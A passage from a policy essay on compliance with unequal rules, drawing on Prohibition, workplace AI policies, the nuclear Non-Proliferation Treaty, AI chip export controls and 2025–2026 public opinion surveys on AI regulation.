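Bootleggers did not report their sales, so economists have had to estimate consumption from its effects. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, Miron and Zwiebel used records of deaths, mental illness and crime. They found that drinking fell at first to about 30% of its earlier level, then rose within several years to 60% or 70%. *From Prohibition to Regulation* describes the law as "massively and openly violated" and notes that some illegal alcohol was poisonous. The estimates are rough, since more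 dangerous alcohol could raise deaths even if people drank no more.

Camilo García-Jimeno (2016), in *The Political Economy of Moral Conflict*, reached a similar figure with a different method. He modeled how cities learned about the harms of Prohibition and adjusted their policing, and fitted the model to city records of crime, police enforcement and alcohol laws. He attributes a 15% increase in the homicide rate to enforcing the ban. As people learned about such harms, local enforcement eased and the alcohol market recovered to 60% of its original size.

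A drop of 30% or 40% is a large effect for a law that so many people ignored. The Wickersham Commission also acknowledged that very large numbers of people had consistently obeyed it. This is evidence that a rule can still be useful despite mass evasion.

Prohibition worked best against large, visible businesses, because a government can close a brewery much more easily than it can check what people drink at home. Blocker reports that the United States had 1,300 breweries making full-strength beer in 1916 and none ten years later. Beer drinking fell steeply, but production moved to smaller, less visible suppliers, and spirits became popular again.

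Evasion may even have helped Prohibition survive. Blocker points out that voters elected Hoover, who supported Prohibition, in 1928, after years of widespread lawbreaking. Supporters of the ban who drank could vote for it and still get alcohol. In his view, the Great Depression ended Prohibition by making the jobs and tax revenue from legal alcohol much more attractive. García-Jimeno puts more weight on what people had learned about crime. The two explanations are compatible, because what people learned could have weakened support for the ban before the Depression gave voters an urgent reason to end it.

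### Workers who ignore their employers' AI rules

An employer's AI policy is a small control regime. It may specify which tools staff can use, what information they can enter and when they must disclose their use. The largest survey of whether staff comply is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), which includes more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries. The University of Melbourne led the survey between November 2024 and January 2025 with KPMG, a consultancy that advises companies on AI. The survey is therefore not completely independent, but it is more independent than most.

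According to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, almost half of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy, and 57% said they hid their use of AI and presented its work as their own. Only 40% said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI, so some of the rule-breakers were probably thinking of older rules, such as those on confidential information.

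These workers used AI enthusiastically but ignored the controls, like the Prohibition supporters who drank. The survey gives little reason to think that they questioned their employer's right to set rules. Half of the employees worried about being left behind if they didn't use AI, and that worry alone is a sufficient motive.

Evidence from the United States suggests why employers might not notice unapproved AI use. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* reports that 38% of employed people on free versions of AI tools used them at least as much for work as for personal tasks. Employers can see little of what happens in a personal account, though many of these people may have had permission. *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites an MIT study that found employees using personal chatbot accounts for work at more than 90% of companies,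 often without approval. That figure doesn't show how many employees do this, since a company with 10,000 employees could be counted because of a handful of them.

Claims that workers are deliberately obstructing AI deserve more scepticism. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) takes its headline figure of 29% from a survey by Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses. ITPro's *How to prevent employees from sabotaging AI rollouts* shows that the survey defined sabotage broadly enough to include opting out of training. An earlier Writer survey had a headline figure of 31%, but Workplace Insight's *A third of employees are quietly sabotaging workplace AI* reports that only around one worker in ten had gone as far as deliberate obstruction or outright refusal.

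Some workers only pretend to follow orders to use AI, and Aftermath's *Welcome To The Resistance* includes first-hand accounts from them. These accounts don't show how common the pretence is. People also avoid AI for more ordinary reasons, and a worker who never opens the company chatbot may just not find it useful. *AI at Work, Quantified* summarises a Gallup poll in which American workers were most likely to use AI when it suited the way they worked and their employer supported it.

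It is also unclear whether concealment is increasing. WalkMe found that the share of American workers who admitted passing off AI work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026, according to Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026). Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* reports that nearly 80% of office workers are open about using it. Both companies sell workplace software, and their results are hard to reconcile with Melbourne's 57%. Atlassian also found that people thought colleagues lazier when they disclosed using AI, even though the work was identical. This suggests that many workers hide their AI use to protect their reputation, whatever they think of the rules.

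Workers may therefore be ashamed to comply with a rule that requires them to disclose AI use, whereas under the poll tax people were ashamed of breaking the rule. As more colleagues admit to using AI, disclosure should become less embarrassing and compliance easier. An employer could speed this up by making it safe to disclose and providing approved tools as good as the forbidden ones, which would probably cost less than monitoring everyone's phone.

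## Do states resist controls that they think unequal?

Employees who dislike a company's AI rules can argue, hide or resign, but governments have more freedom to resist international rules. Nobody can easily make a government sign a treaty, and it can usually leave one it has signed. If unequal treatment makes states resist controls, the effect should be visible in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and bans them for every other member.

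### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. All members except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China renounce nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear sites. In exchange, those five countries promise in Article VI to pursue disarmament in good faith, and Article IV gives every member a right to civilian nuclear technology.

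Tannenwald (2013), in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argues that states will accept unequal rules if there is a principled reason for the inequality. Here the reason was that it would be temporary. Many non-nuclear states now think that the five intend to keep their weapons forever, and that the treaty has become a way of managing the status quo. She describes four grievances:

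- The five have nuclear weapons and their allies shelter behind them, while everyone else has to rely on law and other countries' restraint.
- The IAEA checks that other states are not building weapons, but no agency checks that the five are disarming.
- Inspections are compulsory for non-nuclear members and voluntary for the five.
- The nuclear powers want other states to give up uranium enrichment too, because the same plants can make fuel for reactors or for bombs. They offer supplies from an international fuel bank instead, which an Iranian ambassador called "nuclear apartheid".

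Egypt has a more specific complaint. In 1995 the Arab states let the NPT become permanent in return for a resolution, aimed at Israel's undeclared arsenal, that called for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. The resolution led to nothing for fifteen years. In 2010 the treaty's members agreed to hold a conference on it by 2012, but the conference never took place. Egypt's delegation walked out of an NPT meeting in 2013, and its ambassador said that Middle Eastern countries had been "tricked into giving concessions for promises that never materialized".

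Egypt's walkout is a clearer case of perceived betrayal than American voters leaving the Democrats over NAFTA, because there was a definite promise with a deadline, and Egypt protested publicly when the deadline passed. However, Egypt walked out of a meeting and stayed in the treaty.

### India, the ban treaty and the 2026 conference

India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its leaders called the treaty discriminatory and said they would sign only if the five nuclear-weapon states it recognizes committed to a timetable for eliminating their weapons. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and declared itself a nuclear power after more tests in 1998.

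In 2005 President George W. Bush agreed to sell India civilian nuclear technology, although American policy had for decades ruled out such trade with countries outside the NPT. The group of countries that controls nuclear exports made an exception for India in 2008, even though India's first nuclear test had been the main reason for founding the group. Tannenwald points out that these decisions suggested staying outside the NPT had benefits. Pakistan asked for the same exception and did not get it. It then blocked negotiations on a treaty to stop the production of material for bombs, citing India's special treatment.

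Other states protested by asking for a stricter rule. In 2017, 122 countries voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for everybody. Rodriguez (2019), in *Will the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons affect nuclear deproliferation*, found that its supporters were mostly low-income and middle-income countries. None of the nuclear-armed states has joined. The treaty's supporters objected to the NPT's exemption for five countries rather than to controls on nuclear weapons, and most of them remain in the NPT.

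NPT members review the treaty about every five years. The 2026 Review Conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to fail. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) notes that this had never happened before. Changes between the drafts give some support to the charge of betrayal. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), negotiators removed criticism of countries modernising or expanding their arsenals, as well as a reminder that making the treaty permanent did not entitle the five to keep nuclear weapons permanently.

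Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the treaty's five recognised nuclear-weapon states worked together to delete specific commitments to disarm, though they disagreed about much else. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, had expired in February. Kimball (2026) concludes in an editorial, *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, that none of the five can credibly claim to be keeping its Article VI promise to pursue disarmament.

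However, the conference failed over a different dispute. The American delegation insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused to accept it, and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the Iran conflict the primary cause of failure, but suggests that another dispute might have had the same effect. In 2022 Russia had objected to references to a Ukrainian power plant it occupied. Only the 2015 failure concerned one of the old fairness disputes, the Middle East zone, and that time the United States blocked agreement.

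A group of six non-nuclear states, including Egypt and Brazil, complained afterwards that they had shown flexibility and the nuclear powers had not. They seem to have been ready to accept a document they thought weak and one-sided. The conference ended without agreement even though, according to the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, all the members felt that the process was transparent and that others had heard and respected their views. She was a UN official praising a UN event, but if she was right, countries can have a proper hearing and still refuse to agree.

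### Do states seek the bomb because the rules are unfair?

Critics of Tannenwald's view think that governments decide whether to build nuclear weapons by looking at their enemies, and complain about fairness to excuse what they would have done anyway. Four countries outside the original five have nuclear weapons, and all four had serious security fears:

| Country | Relationship to the NPT | Main security fears |
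|---|---|---|
| India | Never joined | China, which defeated it in a war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964, and Pakistan |
| Israel | Never joined | Hostile neighbours |
| Pakistan | Never joined | India |
| North Korea | Joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003 | The United States and South Korea |

Of the four states, only India made unfairness its central argument over many years, and it also had a dangerous neighbour. Pakistan's objection to the Indian exception was partly about security too, because it feared that India would build a larger stock of bomb material.

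Fear doesn't fully expline which countries have nuclear weapons, because many frightened countries have none. In some cases, alliances are the reason. South Korea and Taiwan were both working on nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and both eventually stopped under pressure from the United States, which they relied on for protection. When allies doubt that protection, they start to reconsider going without nuclear weapons. The European Leadership Network (2026) reports that fear of Russia and declining American support have led NATO countries to discuss a European deterrent. These countries are among the best treated under the present system, so their worry can't be about unfairness.

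Surveys in South Korea also suggest that security matters more than equality. In a 2022 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 71% of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons. About a quarter of those supporters gave prestige as their main reason, and most of the rest mentioned threats. Prestige is related to equality because it is partly about having what the great powers have. Researchers have done far fewer surveys in the poorer countries whose governments complain most about the NPT.

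Foreign Policy In Focus' *Is It's Not Fair a Childish Response to Being Denied Nuclear Weapons* quotes the former American official Christopher Ford, who argues that an unfair arrangement is "a perfectly good solution" if it prevents nuclear catastrophe. He may be right that the inequality is morally legitimate, but a government that disagrees can still refuse to help enforce it.

Tannenwald replies to the critics that many of the loudest complaints come from states that aren't trying to build weapons, so they have nothing to excuse. She thinks the damage appears in these states' resistance to tougher inspections, stricter rules on withdrawal and shared control of nuclear fuel. The German political scientist Harald Müller has also argued that the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states undermine its legitimacy by failing to disarm.

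I find this more convincing than the claim that unfairness drives states to seek the bomb, but it is hard to prove because states may also have other reasons to resist controls. Inspections are expensive and can expose commercial secrets. South Korea called American limits on enrichment unfair, but it also wanted to sell nuclear technology abroad. Tannenwald accepts that such interests play a part. Scheinman (2021) describes a similar disagreement among diplomats, some of whom expect progress on disarmament to influence decisions about nuclear weapons, while others are less sure.

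Iran may soon provide another test. In November 2026 its parliament was debating whether to leave the NPT, as Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported. A senior member told Press TV, in *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026), that the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites had cast doubt on the treaty's relevance. By 23 November several withdrawal bills awaited the leadership's decision, according to RIA Novosti's *Iran has drafted several bills on leaving the NPT* (2026).

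Both RIA Novosti and Press TV belong to governments with an interest in the story, and a politician's claim of a national demand doesn't show what the public thinks. The complaint is still easy to understand, because Iran accepted inspections and Israel, which never did, helped to bomb it. The Western reply is that Iran had been obstructing the inspectors for more than two decades. If Iran leaves, it will be hard to tell whether it left because the rules were unfair or because it had been attacked.

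### Why almost every country belongs to an unfair treaty

The NPT has 191 members by the UN's count. Only North Korea has withdrawn, and no country has built nuclear weapons while under the treaty's inspections, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank.

Most countries gave up little by joining the NPT. They had no plans for a nuclear weapon and could not have afforded one, and the treaty made it less likely that their neighbours would get one. A country can think it outrageous that France has the bomb and still be glad that the country next door does not. In the ultimatum game, a responder who rejected an unfair offer also punished the person who made it, but a small country that rejected the NPT would have harmed itself and its neighbours while the five nuclear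 powers kept their weapons.

Other countries joined more reluctantly. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* suggests that some wanted nuclear weapons but joined because of pressure from allies, the offer of civilian technology and the fear of becoming outcasts. In others, a new government may have regretted its predecessor's signature but found that expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans. Brazil refused to join for three decades, saying the treaty was unfair, then joined in 1998. The five still had their weapons, so the change was mostly in Brazil's own situation, including the end of military rule and of its nuclear rivalry with Argentina.

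These different motives make it hard to measure whether the NPT works. If most members never wanted the bomb, the fact that few have built one is weak evidence that the treaty stopped them. CSIS reports that six of thirteen statistical studies linked the treaty with less proliferation, while the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

The most careful of these studies, by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu in 2016, compared treaty members with non-members that looked about equally likely to join. It estimated that a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for a member. Governments hide their nuclear ambitions, so the comparison may have missed important differences, but these would have to be large to reverse the result. The study is fairly good evidence that a treaty can restrain its members even when many of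 them resent it.

### Do treaties need enforcement?

The NPT figures in a wider debate about why states keep their agreements. The American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in the 1990s that states comply with most treaties most of the time, and that punishment has little to do with it. In their view, governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and once they have signed, officials treat obedience as normal. When a state does break a rule, the cause is often ambiguous wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time it takes to change a country's laws. They therefore favored clarifying the rule and helping the state follow it. Like Tyler's view of drivers, their argument relies on people accepting the rules rather than fearing punishment.

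Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agree that states generally comply with treaties and that there is little enforcement, but deny that enforcement is therefore unnecessary. States often write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway, so they comply. They call a treaty "deep" if it makes states depart a long way from what they would otherwise have done. A deep treaty gives each member more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger penalties.

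In simplified form, a state that cares only about its own interests will comply if

p × L > g

Here g is what a state would gain by cheating, p is the chance that others would find out, and L is what the state would then lose. If cheating is worth 2 and the chance of detection is one half, a penalty above 4 is enough to deter it. If a deeper treaty raises the gain to 10, the penalty has to be above 20, unless inspectors become much better at detecting cheating.

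The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 supports Downs and colleagues, because its equal rules did not stop the Soviet Union from cheating when it thought it wouldn't be caught. The treaty is fair in Tannenwald's sense, since it bans biological weapons for every member, but it provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union, which had helped to write it, secretly ran a biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people and lasted until the early 1990s.

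Inspections can fail too. Iraq belonged to the NPT in the 1980s while secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, and it did some of the work at a site that the IAEA regularly visited. The inspectors checked only the buildings and material that Iraq had declared. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, they learned how much they had missed. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, including to undeclared places.

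The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and Brazil and Egypt have both refused to sign it. Better inspections make cheating easier to detect, but states have to agree to them, and some that resent the NPT won't. Unfairness may therefore weaken the treaty by making cheats harder to catch, even if it never makes any state cheat. The size of this effect is uncertain, because Brazil also wants to keep its enrichment technology secret.

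The penalties are also uneven. Kaplow (2015) found that when a state seeks nuclear weapons, the likelihood of costly enforcement depends significantly on which other nuclear agreements it has joined. Governments may have sensible reasons to choose targets this way, such as saving their effort for states that might change course. But selective punishment is one of non-nuclear states' complaints.

### Chip controls without a bargain

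Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips, and of the equipment for making them, to China. This arrangement is more unequal than the NPT because China did not agree to it and the United States promised nothing in return, neither limits on its own AI nor a share of the benefits.

Chinese buyers have got round the controls on a large scale. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. Chinese companies have also rented chips in data centres abroad.

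Smugglers want money and would probably smuggle chips even if everyone thought the controls were fair. China's lack of consent matters more for policing, because a Chinese customs officer who finds a crate of restricted chips has no reason to report it to Washington. The United States therefore has to intercept the chips before they reach China. Still, the controls have made advanced chips scarcer and more expensive there. A few companies make nearly all of these chips, and when supply is that concentrated, enforcement can replace a good deal of willing compliance.

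China has also responded by developing its own chips and discouraging some purchases of American ones. It might have done so anyway, but the controls gave it a stronger reason. In October 2026 its government proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would not cover access through websites and apps, and the commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Other countries that want these technologies would then face two sets of controls they had no part in writing.

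In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule that divided the world into three groups: 18 close allies would have almost free access to advanced chips, most other countries would face caps on what they could buy, and China and Russia, among others, would remain barred. Several governments in the middle group objected, including some NATO members. The Trump administration cancelled the rule in May, before companies had to comply with it, and said it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Nvidia had also lobbied against the rule because the caps would have reduced its sales. It is hard to know whether the diplomatic or the commercial objection mattered more, but this is one of the few cases where resentment of an unequal technology control may have helped to end it.

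### The Paris Call and sharing the benefits of AI

A voluntary agreement avoids the problem of consent, but not the problem that Downs and colleagues identified. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share warnings about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

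The signatories will probably comply, and it won't tell us much if they do. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. In the NPT the strongest countries wrote the rules and the weaker ones gave something up, whereas here the two strongest stayed out altogether. Nothing suggests that they did so because they thought the terms unfair. (Britain hopes to get wider agreement on its proposed Manchester Compact.)

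Some people think a deal closer to the NPT could attract more countries. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed that the United States and its allies regulate the most advanced AI at home, share its benefits with countries that accept similar rules, and keep advanced chips from those that do not. The benefits could include money, computing power or access to finished models. (How to share AI wealth within a country is a separate problem.)

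The nuclear experience suggests difficulties with sharing either computing power or access to models. Computing power is useful for almost anything, so a country could divert it to purposes that the agreement forbids. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Access to finished models is safer for the supplier, which can monitor their use and cut users off. But that control makes the arrangement rather like the fuel bank, which offered states fuel without the plants to make it. After the reports in July 2026 that the White House was choosing who could use the newest American models, a foreign government might reasonably doubt that its access would last.

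A promise with dates and amounts would be easier to trust than Article VI, which has neither. Countries that gave something up could then see whether the others were keeping their promise, and could make their own restraint depend on it, as Levi's quasi-voluntary taxpayers do.

The larger difficulty is that most countries want advanced AI. The NPT could survive decades of resentment partly because most countries did not want a nuclear weapon, so the typical member gave up little by joining. An agreement to go without the most capable AI systems would require nearly every signatory to give up a lot, so they would have more to gain by cheating and more reason to resent any country that was exempt.

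## How do people see the gains from AI, and what have they done about it?

Governments that bargain over AI have to answer to voters at home, and few of them expect a fair share of the gains. Most voters also want more control over AI, so their discontent with the technology does not mean they reject oversight of it.

### Who do people expect to gain?

In June 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,533 Americans who had jobs or wanted one. Its client was the Groundwork Collaborative, which Semafor describes as a liberal group. Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026) asked who would benefit from the widespread use of AI at work:

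| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Only business owners and executives | 16% |
| Mostly business owners and executives | 35% |
| Owners, executives and workers equally | 27% |
| Mostly workers | 5% |
| Only workers | 1% |
| Nobody | 14% |

The first two answers add up to 51%. The question was reasonably neutral because it offered matching answers on both sides, though the sponsor may have hoped for this result. Most of the 51% also expected workers to get something.

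Another question in the survey was leading. People had to choose between a statement that AI would improve work by freeing up time from repetitive tasks and one that it would make work worse by eliminating jobs and increasing pressure. The second was chosen by 67%. Anyone who expected little change, or fewer but better jobs, had no suitable answer. When Ipsos asked employed people about their own jobs and gave them more options, 34% expected AI to improve the job, 34% expected no effect, 24% expected it to make the job worse and 6% expected it to replace them. Four in ten people earning $100,000 or more expected AI to make their jobs better, compared with 19% of those earning under $50,000.

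The British public is at least as pessimistic about who will gain. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) reports an April survey of 2,000 people by the university's Policy Institute. In it, 65% thought the economic benefits of AI would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, 6% said mainly to workers who became more productive, and 7% thought society would share them fairly. The rest didn't know. In a parallel survey of 506 business decision-makers, 58% also chose investors and large companies.

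A person who thinks investors will get most of the money and deserve it would give the same answer to the King's question as a person who finds that outrageous. The difference matters for link 1, because the people in Magistro and colleagues' experiment tolerated a very unequal outcome. The question also had no answer option for people who expected consumers to gain from lower prices. So far consumers may not have gained much. Of the 396 British employers who said AI had made them more productive, 15% had cut prices as a result and 14% had increased pay or bonuses, while 41% had invested in more technology.

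Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came closer to measuring perceived legitimacy. In March, the pollster asked 1,397 American adults whether the people and organisations leading AI development represented their interests. Only 5% said yes, 47% said no, and 46% said they didn't know enough to say. Among those who said they knew a great deal about AI, 9% said yes and 64% said no.

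### Is discontent growing?

Unease about AI in the US rose quickly and then levelled off. The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the spread of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, to 52% in summer 2023, and was 52% again in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Young people's views have changed more recently. In the June 2026 survey, 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited, the first majority in that age group.

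Expectations about jobs are still getting worse. In June, 71% of Americans told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Quinnipiac found a larger rise in less time, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

Fewer people worry about their own jobs. Only 30% of employed Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI would make their jobs obsolete. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) gives a higher figure, 53%, but a household may contain several workers. Americans are also more likely to expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries (51%) than to narrow it (7%), according to Pew Research Center's survey of 3,488 adults, *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026).

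As with climate policy, people may care about fairness to society as well as to themselves, so those with safe jobs could still resent how the gains from AI are shared. But the workers in Golin and Rauh's experiment were responding to news about their own occupations, and worry about the country in general may change people's politics less.

### Who do people trust to control AI?

Most Americans distrust the companies that build AI, and most distrust the government to regulate it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February Pew survey of 5,119 adults, in which 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. About six in ten lacked confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Democrats had become more sceptical of the government than Republicans, reversing the earlier pattern,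 so some of the distrust of government is probably about who is president rather than whether the government has a right to regulate.

Anthropic (2026) paid for a much larger survey, in which YouGov polled 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025. Anthropic has an interest in how the public sees AI companies, but the results were unfavorable to them. Only 15% of people trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology, compared with 20% each for the federal government and international bodies, and 43% for independent experts.

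Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that people most trusted independent experts to regulate AI. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but its result agrees with Anthropic's. Still, "independent experts" are easy to trust when they are unnamed and have not yet decided anything. A real agency would have members whom some people disliked and would eventually block a product that many people wanted.

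A poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that Americans had little confidence in either political party to manage AI, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

### How much control do they want?

Despite this distrust, large majorities want more control of AI:

| Survey | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
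| Anthropic, November and December 2025, United States | Should the government be involved in developing and regulating AI? | 71% yes |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026, United States | Is the government doing enough to regulate AI? | 74% no, 13% yes |
| King's College London, April 2026, Britain | Should AI companies be closely regulated, even if that slows development, or free to develop AI as fast as possible, even at the risk of unintended harm? | 66% closely regulated, 13% free |
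| Navigator Research, October 2026, United States | Should there be more or less regulation of AI? | 66% more, 12% less |

Of the four questions, only King's mentioned a downside of regulation, which makes its 66% more impressive. But it also made the alternative sound reckless, since few people will choose an option that pairs freedom to move "as fast as possible" with a warning about harm.

Later polls found the same demand. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, 86% supported independent safety standards, the figure Austin quoted, and 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Just before the November elections, *Ahead of the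 Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) found that most people wanted more regulation of both AI and data centres, and that distrust of big technology companies crossed party lines.

The best evidence that support for government involvement is more than dislike of AI comes from the people who use AI most. About 6% of Anthropic's sample used AI every day both at work and at home. They were much less likely than others to want AI development slowed or stopped, but 74% wanted the government involved, about the same share as among everyone else.

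People agree much less about who should be in charge. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, carried out for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in spring 2025. When asked how important it was that "a responsible entity" should oversee the most capable AI systems, 78% gave a score of at least six out of ten. The wording made it hard to object, because it already described the overseer as responsible.

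Sargent and colleagues then asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate such systems. The most popular answer was "none of the above", which they interpret as having no opinion. That is plausible for some people, but others may have meant that they trusted nobody on the list. Among those who chose an option, more than half picked a partnership, either between countries or between government and business. Concern about Chinese leadership in AI made people more likely to choose the American government or private firms.

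A new regulator would therefore start with strong public support for its purpose, but it would still have to persuade people that it had the right to decide.

### An experiment on which rules people prefer

Ordinary polls ask about one policy at a time, so they reveal little about which features of a policy matter most. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. In December 2025, 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States compared proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. Each proposal:

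- prioritised either safety or innovation
- gave authority to either governments or technology companies
- applied either nationally or internationally.

People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it prioritised safety rather than innovation. If the two versions appeared equally often, people chose safety-first proposals about 56% of the time and innovation-first proposals about 44%. They also preferred governments to companies and international rules to national ones, but only by roughly 3 points each. Even the less popular versions scored above the middle of a seven-point scale, so most people seem to prefer an imperfect set of rules to none.

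Some countries differed from the average. Brazilians slightly preferred to let technology companies regulate themselves, while Indians and South Africans had no significant preference. Chinese participants preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference, which is a problem for anyone hoping for a treaty, since these two countries matter most. In China, even the preference for safety was too small to rule out chance.

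People who distrusted the government supported regulation of AI about as much as people who trusted it. This is evidence against a simple version of the legitimacy argument, in which people reject rules because they distrust whoever makes them. But because approving of a rule is much easier than obeying it, the result might not hold for the companies and engineers who would have to obey these rules. Most participants were people the rules would protect.

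Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that regulation is more likely to win compliance if it matches what citizens want. But their experiment measured preferences, not compliance, and its proposals did not mention who would pay, who would gain, or whether the people affected would get a hearing, which other research suggests are important. We therefore can't tell whether people would still prefer a safety-first policy if they thought it protected the profits of the largest companies.

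### Why hasn't AI divided voters more?

Few politicians were campaigning on AI, although they have an obvious reason to if so many people expect to lose from it. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024.

Some participants read a statement by a fictional politician about AI and automation, while a control group read nothing. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. In the pessimistic version, he or she predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two. Readers had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue. Everyone then said whether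 politicians should intervene, and whether they would sign a petition on Change.org. They could choose an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition.

In the control group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The statements changed people's answers by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses as a reason | Were willing to sign a petition |
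|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

The statements tended to moderate people's views. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic, while the pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic. To rally supporters, a politician needs a message that strengthens their existing beliefs, and these messages did the opposite. Battiston and colleagues also think politicians are cautious because nobody knows who the long-term winners and losers will be.

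The pessimistic statement, which is closest to what an anti-AI politician would say, made people keener on intervention and had no significant effect on their willingness to sign. The researchers' conclusion that politicising AI makes people less willing to act is therefore too strong for that statement. The experiment is also weak evidence about real campaigns, in which voters hear a message many times from a party they already like or dislike. The effects on policy preferences had disappeared when the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later.

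Across the whole sample, almost 43% of people said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did, so what people say in surveys can be a poor guide to what they will do. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. Battiston and colleagues could not match the signatures to the statements people had read, so they don't know whether any of the statements affected signing.

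Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, think there is already a political division over AI that someone could exploit. In November 2023 they surveyed about 6,000 Americans and Canadians on how a company's use of AI would affect profits, prices, quality, wages and jobs, and grouped people who gave similar answers. The largest group, 37.5%, thought companies would profit while workers and consumers lost. Another 33.5% thought AI would make workers better at their jobs and improve products. The rest expected little change or didn't know.

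The first group was more likely than the second to want AI taxed and regulated, and to want less immigration. Its members were more likely to have voted for Donald Trump in 2020 in the United States, and for the left-wing New Democrats in Canada. These are correlations, so people's politics may have shaped their views on AI, or the other way round.

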